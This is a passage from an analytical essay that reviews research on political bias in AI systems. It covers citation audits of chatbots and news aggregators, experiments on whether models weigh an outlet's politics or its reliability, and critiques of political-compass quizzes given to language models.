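*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) used the politics of Iceland's population as its baseline and found a lean in the opposite direction. The study tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of a referendum on reopening membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions by searching the web.

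The researchers scored Icelandic outlets using a 2024 national survey that asked people about their politics and the media they used. An outlet's score is the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left, relative to the population. The system made 153 references to nine of the surveyed outlets, and their citation-weighted score was +0.17, to the right of the population. Outlets with right-leaning audiences received 57% of the references. On a second axis, from nationalist to internationalist, the average source matched the population. An auditor could therefore report either a lean or no lean from the same references, depending on the axis, and the second axis is arguably more relevant to a vote about the EU.

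Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions again a few days later with the same Gemini model, the same search tool and a nearly identical prompt. The main difference was that the model had to return its citations as a structured list instead of writing them at the end of its answer. The score in the second run was −0.01. The model cited the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, 50 times, compared with none in the first run.

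As the researchers stress, the +0.17 describes one configuration of one service, so it isn't a stable property of Gemini. It also comes from a small sample of nine outlets in a country of under 400,000 people. The study is still useful as a counterexample to the idea that AI systems always favour outlets on the left. It also shows the risk of collecting citations through one interface and drawing conclusions about another. Yang's figures are similarly limited to 12 models as they were in the spring of 2025.

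### Counts with AllSides labels

Advocacy groups and AllSides itself have published many counts of this kind, mostly for news aggregators. AllSides' *Google News Bias 2026* reports that 73% of stories came from outlets on the left (12% left and 61% lean left), 25% from the centre and 1% from the right. Weinzierl and Mastrine, in *NewsBreak Bias Analysis, 2025*, looked at 140 articles on NewsBreak, another aggregator, and found 60% from the left, 8% from the centre and 21% from the right.

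Comparing Google News with NewsBreak is more informative than comparing either with an equal split. The figures for both use AllSides labels, so a general tendency to place outlets too far left would affect both. NewsBreak found many stories from right-rated outlets, which suggests that a shortage of such stories can't fully explain Google News's 1%. The comparison doesn't show that Google should have chosen the same stories, because the two services may have different quality standards and different readers.

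AllSides warns that changes to its labels affect comparisons over time. It gives the example of the Guardian, which it moved from lean left to left in November 2024 and which supplied 6% of Google News stories in 2025. That move would add six points to the share of stories rated left even if Google changed nothing, though it wouldn't affect the combined share for left and lean left.

The Media Research Center draws stronger conclusions from its counts. In April 2026 its site NewsBusters reported that Google News had carried 183 left-leaning stories about the war with Iran and only six right-leaning ones, and said that Google "suppresses" right-leaning media. The disparity is too large for any plausible set of labels to remove. But suppression means that Google held back stories it would otherwise have shown. Establishing that would require knowing how many stories right-leaning outlets published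 about the war and how Google's ranking treated comparable stories from each side. A ratio of left to right also leaves out the centre, which can make a mostly centrist selection look lopsided.

### Partisan sites that the lists miss

Ratings cover established outlets best, and some of the most partisan sources are new. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports for NPR that ChatGPT used sites posing as local news in its answers about important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claims to cover Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about one Democratic candidate. When NPR asked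 which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first and cited the Beacon.

A citation audit could miss slant that comes from unrated outlets. Suppose an assistant cites Reuters five times and a site like the Beacon, which has no rating, five times. The auditor drops the unrated citations, so Reuters makes up 100% of those left and the assistant scores as perfectly centrist.

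DomainDemo can't score sites launched after April 2022, when its data end. One such site is the Alaska Independent, a partisan publication aimed at Alaska's Senate race, which registered its website in May 2026. Yang's coverage rate of 98.6% doesn't account for new sites, since it applies only to outlets already on the list of news sites. An audit that used the same list today would put a new site among the 91% of citations that don't count as news, so its missing score would go unnoticed.

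In a September audit described in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan local-news sites, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. ChatGPT had the highest citation rate (70.8%) and Grok the lowest (29.2%). Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so small differences mean little. Claude's 50% and Gemini's 41.7%, for example, are two answers apart. Because the prompts involved these particular sites, the 48.2% figure isn't an estimate of how often chatbots cite them in ordinary use. NewsGuard sells source ratings that appear inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

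Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one, although there were equal numbers of sites on each side. This gap could reflect how much the sites published rather than a preference for the left. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they published about three times as much, a chatbot that picked articles at random would produce roughly the same ratio.

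This is also the best argument against using supply as the baseline. A chatbot that cited partisan sites in proportion to their output would pass the test, even though the side that paid for more articles would get more citations and users would be reading campaign material that looks like local news.

### Gaps that survive relabelling

Despite these problems, some differences are too large to attribute to how outlets are labelled. Right-leaning outlets received 0.3% of OpenAI's citations, or about 23 of 7,643. Moving an outlet from centre to right narrows the gap between left and right by that outlet's share of citations, so an auditor who accepted Yang's left-leaning group would have to move centre outlets with 14.2% of citations to the right to make the two sides equal. The Financial Times has only 7.0%. Reuters has enough, but AllSides rates it centre and confirmed that rating in 2025.

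With the AllSides labels from the table, the left-leaning share is 34.4%, and the result is even harder to overturn. If the auditor relabelled every centre outlet outside OpenAI's top 20 as right-leaning, the right-leaning share would still rise only to about 24.5%.

That holds for the range of opinion among American rating agencies, but not for every conceivable idea of the centre. A socialist critic who saw Reuters and the Financial Times as defenders of business interests could put both on the right. With Yang's other labels unchanged, OpenAI's models would then lean right by 30.1% to 14.5%. Moving DomainDemo's zero point to account for Democrats sharing more sites would also shrink the left-leaning group and enlarge the right-leaning one, though the size of the change can't be calculated from the published shares.

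A citation audit can therefore support the descriptive claim that in the spring of 2025, AI search systems from three companies very rarely cited news outlets that Republicans shared much more than Democrats did. Readers who want conservative reporting have reason to care about that, whatever the cause. The cause could be a political preference in the system, the search engine it uses, the supply of articles, or the licensing deals with publishers that MRC Free Speech America objected to. It could also be a preference for reliable outlets, which received 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations by the paper's quality ratings.

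## Do models respond to an outlet's politics, its reliability or its reputation?

An AI system that chose outlets only for their reliability could still cite more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones, because rating agencies tend to give left-leaning outlets better marks for accuracy. A count of citations can't distinguish this from a political preference. To tell them apart, researchers need separate scores for each outlet's politics and reliability, and a sample with enough reliable right-leaning outlets and unreliable left-leaning ones.

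### Reactions to a user's choice of news

Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, tried to answer this question with six models chosen in June 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model received 16 statements about each of just under 100 news outlets. In half of the statements the user planned to do something in the outlet's favour, such as promoting it on social media, and in the other half something against it, such as refusing any information from it. GPT-3.5, itself one of the six models, coded each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or critique (−1). The models differed a lot in how often they praised or criticised the user. GPT-3.5 did so in 88% of its replies and Claude 3 Sonnet in 35%.

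Peterson then ran a regression for each model, which estimates how much each variable matters when the others stay the same:

favourability = a + b₁ × ideology + b₂ × ideology² + b₃ × reliability + b₄ × (statement is against the outlet)

The ideology and reliability scores came from Ad Fontes Media, and the squared ideology term captures any less favourable responses to extreme outlets on either side. Reliability was a statistically significant predictor for four of the six models. Ideology was significant for three (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 32B), all of which responded less favourably to right-leaning outlets. Peterson concluded that trustworthiness influences praise and critique more than ideology does.

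That conclusion depends on the regression. Before any adjustment, the favourability of a reply correlated about as weakly with an outlet's ideology (−0.05) as with its reliability (+0.06).

One of the eight pairs of statements is also labelled the wrong way round. Peterson counts "I'm giving my uncle the silent treatment because he supports" the outlet as favourable to the outlet, and the version in which the uncle opposes it as unfavourable. Most models probably reacted to the silent treatment itself, so the mistake may have had little effect, but any effect would have made the results less clear.

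The ratings have problems too. Peterson took them from a third party's copy of 2019 Ad Fontes data, stored in an online repository named after a different rater, MBFC. Peterson cites Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) for the meaning of the reliability scale. That paper dates the company's first large project with several analysts to June 2019, so some of the copied scores may predate the method that supposedly produced them.

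The copy places NewsMax and the Daily Signal, both conservative outlets, to the left of centre. Peterson noticed this and considered AllSides' placement of them on the right more accurate. A lost minus sign or a shifted row could explain the error. The two outlets account for only 32 of about 1,560 replies per model, so correcting their scores would probably not change the main result. But nobody seems to have checked the other scores against the original, and an error in a reliability score would be much harder to spot than NewsMax's placement on the left.

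### The same replies with AllSides labels

Peterson repeated the analysis with AllSides labels, coded from −2 (left) to +2 (right), instead of the Ad Fontes ideology scores. The two measures correlate at 0.8. Results were similar for most models, but ideology was no longer significant for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it now outweighed reliability for Llama 3 70B.

Judging whether either change is meaningful requires putting the coefficients on a common scale, because each coefficient gives the effect of one point and the size of a point differs between ratings. One point on the AllSides scale is the whole step from centre to lean right, while the Ad Fontes scores in this sample run from −28 to +44 for ideology and from 1 to 62 for reliability. Peterson compares the raw coefficients in one passage, writing that in the rerun GPT-3.5's coefficient for reliability is larger than its coefficient for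 ideology. In the table it is smaller in magnitude (0.019 against −0.048).

A common remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the variable's standard deviation, which measures how widely the outlets are spread. The standard deviations are 18.0 for Ad Fontes ideology, 1.43 for AllSides ideology and 15.0 for reliability. Applied to Peterson's rounded coefficients, this gives approximately:

| Model | Ideology (Ad Fontes) | Reliability | Ideology (AllSides) | Reliability in the rerun |
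| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.11 | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.16 | 0.19 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | −0.23 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.31 |

An effect of −0.11 lowers the odds of a more favourable reply by about 10%. GPT-3.5's reliability effect is now the larger one, so Peterson's conclusion about that model was right, although it was based on a wrong comparison.

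Gemini's ideology effect is practically the same with both scales. It lost significance in the rerun mainly because there was less data, as about a quarter of the replies were about outlets without an AllSides label. In a simpler regression that Peterson ran as a check, the effect is significant with either scale. These results don't support Peterson's interpretation that the rerun shows a weaker ideological effect in Gemini.

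Llama's figures did change, from slightly more weight on reliability to about twice as much weight on ideology as on reliability. But the standard error of its reliability effect is about 0.09 in both versions, so the estimates of 0.19 and 0.10 could easily reflect the same underlying effect. Politics and reliability also vary only between outlets, so 16 replies about one outlet don't count as 16 independent observations. The data can't establish which of the two matters more for Llama.

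Even the rescaled figures depend on which outlets are in the sample. Adding more outlets from the far left and far right would increase the standard deviation of ideology and make politics appear more important, even though the model would treat every outlet as before.

### Confounder or hidden slant?

The AllSides rerun replaced only the ideology scores and kept the reliability scores from Ad Fontes, because Peterson found no other public measure of reliability. But MBFC publishes factuality ratings, and Lin and colleagues had already combined six sets of quality ratings into one list of more than 11,000 websites in 2023. Rerunning the analysis with either source would have been more informative, since the main conclusion depends on the reliability scores.

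Reliability may be a confounder, meaning that it is related to an outlet's politics and separately affects how a model responds to the outlet. In Peterson's data, outlets further to the right tend to have lower reliability scores (a correlation of −0.48). If these outlets really are less accurate, a model that responds only to accuracy will respond less favourably to them on average, and a researcher who doesn't control for reliability will mistake this for political slant.

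A conservative critic would reply that the reliability scores are themselves slanted. If so, the adjustment hides the very thing the researcher is looking for. A little algebra shows how. Let Q be an outlet's true accuracy and P its politics, with positive numbers on the right, and suppose a model penalises right-wing outlets:

F = Q − 0.5P

Here F is the favourability of its replies. Suppose the raters penalise them as well, by an amount k, so that the published reliability score is R = Q − kP. Then Q = R + kP, and substituting this into the formula for F gives

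F = R + (k − 0.5)P

The estimated ideology coefficient is therefore k − 0.5, the raters' penalty minus the model's. If the raters are fair (k = 0), the estimate is the true value of −0.5. If they share the model's slant exactly (k = 0.5), the estimate is zero, and the researcher reports an unbiased model. If the raters are too lenient towards the right, the estimate exaggerates the model's slant.

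Nobody knows k, but the agencies' methods mix politics with reliability. The same Ad Fontes analysts score an article for both on the same call, and the bottom of the reliability scale includes articles that are an "unfair attempt at persuasion", which is close to a description of bias. In Peterson's data, reliability correlates with squared ideology at −0.79 when both scores come from Ad Fontes, but at −0.58 when the ideology score comes from AllSides. This gap may arise partly because analysts mark an article down for reliability when they have just found it extreme. It could also arise because AllSides' five labels don't separate very extreme outlets from moderately extreme ones.

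Media Bias Fact Check makes the connection explicit. Its credibility rating is a total out of 10, with up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for lack of bias, up to two for web traffic and one for having existed for at least ten years. Six points or more count as high credibility, and three to five as medium. Take two young outlets with the same factual record:

| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
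| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual reporting ("high") | 3 | 3 |
| Bias | 3 ("least biased") | 1 ("right") |
| Traffic (medium) | 1 | 1 |
| Ten years or more | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 (high credibility) | 5 (medium credibility) |

A researcher who adjusts for this rating is also adjusting partly for bias. An outlet labelled "left" would lose the same two points, so the formula doesn't favour either side. But if MBFC's idea of the centre were too far left, more right-wing than left-wing outlets would wrongly lose points.

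Even on its own, the factual rating partly reflects politics. One-sidedness makes up 10% of it, alongside failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%) and transparency (25%). An outlet with a perfect record on everything else would drop from "very high" to "high" for being one-sided, and so lose a credibility point on top of those it loses for bias. Conversely, poor sourcing could make an outlet look more partisan under MBFC's older bias score, because one of the four components in the 2018 version that *Media Bias Assessors* describes was "factual/sourcing".

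Surveys of public trust offer some evidence on which reading is right. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared MBFC's factual ratings of 27 American outlets with a YouGov survey of how much people trust them. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.77 for Independents and −0.47 for Republicans. Republicans tended to put more trust in outlets that MBFC rates as less factual, although with so few outlets this correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

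The Independents' figure supports the favourable reading, because it suggests that MBFC's factual ratings don't just reflect Democrats' opinions. But people may trust an outlet because they agree with it or because it is famous, so none of these figures shows which outlets get their facts right.

Peterson's study therefore supports only the claim that, among outlets Ad Fontes considered equally reliable in 2019, three of the six models showed no clear political preference and the other three responded somewhat less favourably to outlets on the right. Calling the first three unbiased in this respect requires trusting the reliability scores. Without that trust, the result shows only that these models and Ad Fontes assess the outlets similarly.

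### When a model rates the outlets itself

The models in Peterson's experiment saw only an outlet's name, not its articles, so they were reacting to what they had learned in training from the outlet's own writing or from what other people had written about it. That includes the outlet's reputation and probably its published ratings. If a model places outlets where a rating agency does, the agreement may therefore come from the agency's own ratings in the training data.

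The close match that Hernandes and Corsi found between GPT-4's ratings and MBFC's is less impressive for this reason. It also covers only the 1,975 websites that GPT-4 rated, although the paper reports the correlation of 0.89 as if it applied to all 5,877. GPT-4 abstained more often on little-known sites and on those that MBFC considers centrist, which are the hardest cases. In a test of how well it separated sites on the left or right from those near the centre, GPT-4 scored 0.77 on the sites it had rated and 0.54 when the others were included, where 0.5 is chance.

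GPT-4 also placed sites 0.08 points further left than MBFC did, on a scale from −3 to +3. Hernandes and Corsi call this a left-leaning bias. It is at least as natural to read it as a right-leaning bias, since someone who sees more outlets as left-wing is usually further to the right.

Smaller models can do something similar with even coarser labels. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) gave several models only an outlet's name. Llama 3 70B reproduced MBFC's label of left, centre or right for 87% of outlets. Always guessing the most common label would have been right for 43%. For MBFC's three levels of factuality, the model was right for 57%, no better than always guessing the most common level, although its mistakes were smaller. The name apparently gave this model much more information about an outlet's politics than about its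 accuracy. Llama 3 70B was also the model for which ideology outweighed reliability in Peterson's rerun. The two results are consistent, but they are weak evidence because they come from a single model.

The largest audit of this kind is by Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, which they later extended to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They asked each model to rate the credibility of 7,523 websites from 0 to 1, given only the web address. The models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, but with the experts' ratings at only 0.50. If two typical models agreed only because both were tracking what the experts track, their correlation would be about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Taking the expert ratings into account leaves a correlation of

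(0.79 − 0.50²) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.72

The models therefore share a good deal that isn't in the expert ratings. Yang and Menczer suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Some of what the models share is wrong. Five of the nine, for example, mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. An auditor who gets similar answers about an outlet from nine models shouldn't treat them as nine independent opinions.

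*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) found nearly the same pattern, with correlations of 0.72 among nine models and 0.45 with experts. The figures are rough because the study covered only 20 outlets and its experts were 32 people with a background in journalism or media studies. They still suggest that models share opinions of outlets well beyond the American media.

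Yang and Menczer also looked for political slant. For 2,683 websites, they subtracted the expert rating from each model's rating, then compared the results for sites with left-leaning and right-leaning American audiences. Seven of the nine models overrated left-leaning sites relative to right-leaning ones. This method also adjusts for reliability, and it showed slant more often than Peterson's did.

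Subtracting expert ratings from a model's ratings can mislead when the model rates most sites near the middle of the scale. Suppose a model with no political preference halves the distance between each expert rating and 0.5. If experts give left-leaning sites an average of 0.9 and right-leaning sites 0.5, the model gives them 0.7 and 0.5. It seems to favour the right because it underrates only the left-leaning sites. Experts did rate left-leaning sites higher in the study, so this effect would have made a tilt to the left look smaller, which makes the finding of one more convincing. However, the paper mostly reports test statistics, and with thousands of websites even a small tilt will be statistically significant.

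The expert ratings combine six sources, including MBFC, Ad Fontes and NewsGuard. The models' true tilt to the left is larger than the study found if these raters are too harsh on the right, as their conservative critics believe, and smaller if they are too lenient. The tilt is also easy to change. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when given one added sentence telling them to identify as a Republican.

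Wenzel Neves and colleagues report a much closer match with MBFC. They asked three models about 47 outlets, 27 American and 20 German, and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.97 for political bias and factual reporting. Most of the outlets were well known, which probably explains much of the difference from Yang and Menczer's 0.50. The researchers also checked whether the models mentioned MBFC or AllSides when explaining their ratings. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, named MBFC 88 times and AllSides 45 times, Llama 3.3 70B named them a few times, and Mixtral 8x7B never did. Such mentions appeared in fewer than 2% of GPT-OSS's explanations, but a model can use a rating without naming it, so the true share may be higher.

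In the study, MBFC's factual ratings of the American outlets correlate at 0.81 with Llama's ratings and at 0.77 with Independents' trust. Two rankings that both match a third this closely must also correlate with each other, in this case at about 0.25 or higher, but the study reports −0.05 between Llama's ratings and Independents' trust. The likely reason is that the researchers asked Llama about credibility separately for each comparison, using MBFC's categories in one prompt and YouGov's in another, and Llama ranked the outlets differently each time. If so, part of Llama's close agreement with MBFC came from being prompted with MBFC's categories. An error in the calculations is also possible.

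Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models look closer to the left because they follow the experts, who are closer to the left. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the experts are right. Human raters can also reason circularly. Van Zandt supported MBFC's good opinion of Ad Fontes partly by noting that the Ad Fontes chart was close to MBFC's own ratings.

### The same article under another name

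An experiment can isolate the effect of an outlet's name by changing the name and leaving the article alone. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models from six providers. For the part with real news, the researchers used 3,855 events for which AllSides had collected one article each from the left, the centre and the right, and asked a model to choose one of the three. In one version the model saw only the titles and texts. In another it also saw the outlets' names. In three more the researchers swapped the names so that, for example, the right-wing outlet's article appeared under the left-wing outlet's name.

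Outlet names had a large effect on the models' choices. Most of the larger models chose articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the source, and swapping the names shifted their choices towards whichever article carried a favoured name. Models could still favour a right-wing article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Smaller models were less affected by names.

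When Khan and colleagues took outlet names into account, they found that much of the models' apparent preference for left-leaning content was a preference for certain outlets, which they call a latent source preference. A model that picks a left-wing outlet's article may be responding to the outlet's name, the argument or the quality of the writing, and an auditor who only tallies its choices by AllSides label can't tell which.

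A model's preference for an outlet can depend on how the outlet is named. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the service's X handle. The service's politics and accuracy were the same in both cases, so the simplest explanation is that the model didn't associate the handle with the organisation's reputation.

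Models' direct assessments of outlets are also an imperfect guide to which outlets they favour in practice. Khan and colleagues compared rankings obtained by asking models directly with rankings inferred from the models' choices between equivalent articles under different outlet names. How closely the two rankings agreed varied widely. Credibility ratings like those in Yang and Menczer's audit may therefore not predict which sources the same model would pick when answering a question.

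The swaps can't show why a model favours a name. The favoured outlets were mostly on the left or in the centre, but many also have a reputation for accuracy, so a preference for their politics would produce much the same choices as a preference for their reputation. Frequency in the training data doesn't explain the choices. In the ten training datasets that Khan and colleagues examined, Fox News appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" more often than some outlets that the models ranked much higher. A cleaner test would use invented outlets and independently vary their stated political position and stated record of corrections.

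### Filling the gaps with a model's ratings

Some researchers already use models to supply missing outlet ratings. Hernandes and Corsi (2024) needed the political leanings of 3,082 British and American outlets for *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, but MBFC had rated only 951. GPT-4o supplied another 307, about a quarter of the ratings they used. They justified this by the high correlation in their earlier study, and checked a tenth of the new labels by hand without finding a conflict with other raters.

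This is a reasonable compromise for an audit of a search engine, but it would be circular for an audit of a chatbot, because the chatbot and the model supplying the reference ratings have probably learned the same reputations. The model also has to fill in ratings for the outlets that MBFC hasn't rated, which are often obscure. In the earlier study, GPT-4's agreement with MBFC was weakest for the least popular websites, with a correlation of 0.64.

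## What does a political-compass quiz measure when a language model takes it?

A political quiz doesn't involve news outlets, so what a model has learned about their reputations can't make the test circular. The quiz instead measures the model's answers against a scoring key that its authors designed for people.

Most researchers use the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements about the economy, the respondent's country, personal values, wider society, religion and sex. Respondents must answer each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then places them on two axes from −10 to +10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The website doesn't publish its scoring formula.

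### From an answer to a coordinate

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and looking for weights that explained the results. Their version predicted the coordinates of 50 sets they had held back with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Apart from a constant, each coordinate is a simple sum:

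C = Σ v(q, a)

Here v(q, a) is the value the key gives to answer a on statement q. One of the economic statements is "the freer the market, the freer the people". Suppose the key gives it −0.55 for "strongly disagree", −0.3 for "disagree", +0.3 for "agree" and +0.55 for "strongly agree". These numbers are invented, but the total range is realistic. Answering "agree" moves a model's score 0.3 points to the right.

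In the reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one, about restricting multinationals' power to create monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. The reconstruction can't show why the website chose these weights, or why it gave the monopoly statement no weight. It is also unclear whose politics the zero point represents. Debevc and colleagues warn that it needn't match the average views of the public in any country.

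The sum also combines how consistently a model takes one side with how strongly it answers. If every economic statement had the invented values above, a model that mildly took the left-wing side on all 18 would score −5.4. A model that strongly took the left-wing side on 14 and strongly took the right-wing side on four would score −5.5. The compass would put them in almost the same place, even though the first model's answers are moderate and consistent while the second's are strong and mixed.

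A model that agrees with everything also wouldn't score as neutral, because most of the social statements are ones that authoritarians would tend to agree with, such as those in favour of "an eye for an eye" or against sex outside marriage. Agreement counts in the same direction for 31 of the 43 social statements, so a model that always gave the same extreme answer would score more than four points from the centre of the social axis. Debevc and colleagues say that always choosing "strongly disagree" gives an authoritarian score of +4.36. They probably reversed the sign, since in their own experiments an instruction that made models more agreeable moved them towards the authoritarian end.

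### Does a stable attitude produce the answers?

Giving a political-compass quiz to people makes sense if they already have political attitudes and those attitudes produce their answers. Giving it to a language model requires the same assumption. If the assumption holds, the model should take the same side when the auditor rewords a question or asks it to answer in its own words, and training it on unrelated text should change its answers little.

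In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first showed each model the statements and the four options without insisting on a choice. Even the most compliant model gave a valid answer to only 76% of the statements, and four models never did. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid answers, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. The quiz can't score such answers, so ten of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had used prompts meant to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues' own most forceful prompt said that unless the model chose an option, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die, but GPT-4 still hardly ever chose one.

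Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced, that side is a poor guide to its values. Their argument holds for what users normally see. A forced choice could still show which side a model favors when it can't stay neutral, but only if it picks the same side each time.

To check this, they gave two of the more compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the whole quiz in ten almost identical wordings. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2), with the economic score first, when asked for its "perspective" and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" each statement. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both shifts are about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own 2020 chart. Across the wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian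 quarter of the compass every time.

Röttger and colleagues also asked the two models to write texts, such as blog posts and opinion pieces, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5's majority answer changed on 19 statements and Mistral's on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. The researchers describe this as a shift towards right-leaning, libertarian answers.

A general tendency to disagree is a simpler explanation for the libertarian part, and could account for nearly all of it. Under the scoring key, if a model just disagreed more often, about 72% of its changes on social statements (31 out of 43) would count as libertarian. The percentages in the study correspond to 11 of 13 changes for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. On the economic axis, agreement counts as left-wing for half the statements and right-wing for the other half. There, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 changes and 7 of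 Mistral's 10 went to the right, but those numbers are too small to establish a shift.

### Settings, wording and irrelevant training

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) collected 2,693 test results from four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3), using the same ten wordings. They also varied three settings that control how a model generates text. Temperature (how random the output is) and the number of candidate words considered at each step had no detectable effect. The number of alternative continuations explored in parallel changed Falcon's scores on both axes. The paper's table also shows an effect on Llama's social score, which is missing from the text.

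Wording mattered more, significantly affecting the economic scores of all four models but only Gemma's social score. The researchers report significance tests for these effects, not how far the scores moved on the compass.

They then fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained it a little further on a particular collection of text. Half of the collections were political and half were not. The table shows how far the average economic score moved, in either direction:

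| Text used for fine-tuning | Political? | Llama 3 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | No | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| News articles labelled by political leaning | Yes | 2.43 | 3.29 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | No | 0.53 | 4.28 |
| Summaries of political news | Yes | 0.96 | 2.36 |
| General conversations | No | 2.17 | 3.93 |
| Conversations with voters about politics | Yes | 0.07 | 2.19 |

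Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's score by more than a fifth of the economic axis, and training on mathematics problems moved Llama's by 3.20 points. The models probably did not learn an economic philosophy from this material.

Kamal and colleagues' data show that a large shift can occur without any political cause. They go too far, however, in concluding that the content of the text made no difference because political and neutral collections produced significant shifts about equally often. A count of significant results does not measure the size of the shifts, and the labelled news articles moved both models much further than the film reviews did.

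Fine-tuning may simply have made some models worse at answering. Random answers average out near the centre, so a left-leaning model that became less coherent would seem to move to the right. This explanation is plausible because the researchers had to discard some tests when fine-tuned models couldn't answer every question. It would still be a problem for the quiz, since an auditor would see only that the score had changed.

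Survey researchers have known for decades that people change their answers when a question is reframed, though Kamal and colleagues say they don't. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers shift, and make the more defensible claim that models are far less stable than people.

### A measure based on survey research

The choice of statements may be part of the problem. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that the Political Compass has published little about how it developed or tested its statements, one of which is about whether astrology is accurate. They built an alternative from political questions in the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades.

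Researchers put 89 statements from two sources to 11 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each statement appeared in its original form, reworded, and with its politics reversed. Each version came with ten different openings, making 30 prompts per statement. Running each prompt three times per model produced 88,110 answers, mostly in free text. A classifier labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

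Following political science, the researchers treat an ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, so a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite doesn't have one. Their formula reflects this. For the statements on each side,

bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

where A, D and N are the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers. The total is

(bias on right-wing statements − bias on left-wing statements) / 2

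which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, while it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its total is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would get (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so a habit of agreeing no longer looks like a political view.

None of the models clearly leaned right. Models trained to follow instructions leaned left, though the furthest left were only about halfway to the end of the scale, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. With the same scoring formula, GPT-3.5 came out further left on the Political Compass statements than on the World Values Survey statements. The choice of statements made a statistically significant difference for four of the 11 models. The models still ranked similarly on the two sets, with rank correlations of 0.71 on economic issues and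 0.60 on cultural ones. If there were no ties, the two sets put 47 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order on economic issues and 44 on cultural ones.

Faulborn and colleagues say that the Political Compass exaggerates bias. Their claim relies on the World Values Survey as ground truth, but that survey's long record comes from people, and applying it to a model requires the same assumption about stable attitudes. One of their examples also doesn't support the claim. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, so the Political Compass statement produced the more right-wing answer. Many people would also agree with both statements without contradicting themselves.

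### Eleven quizzes, mostly with the same result

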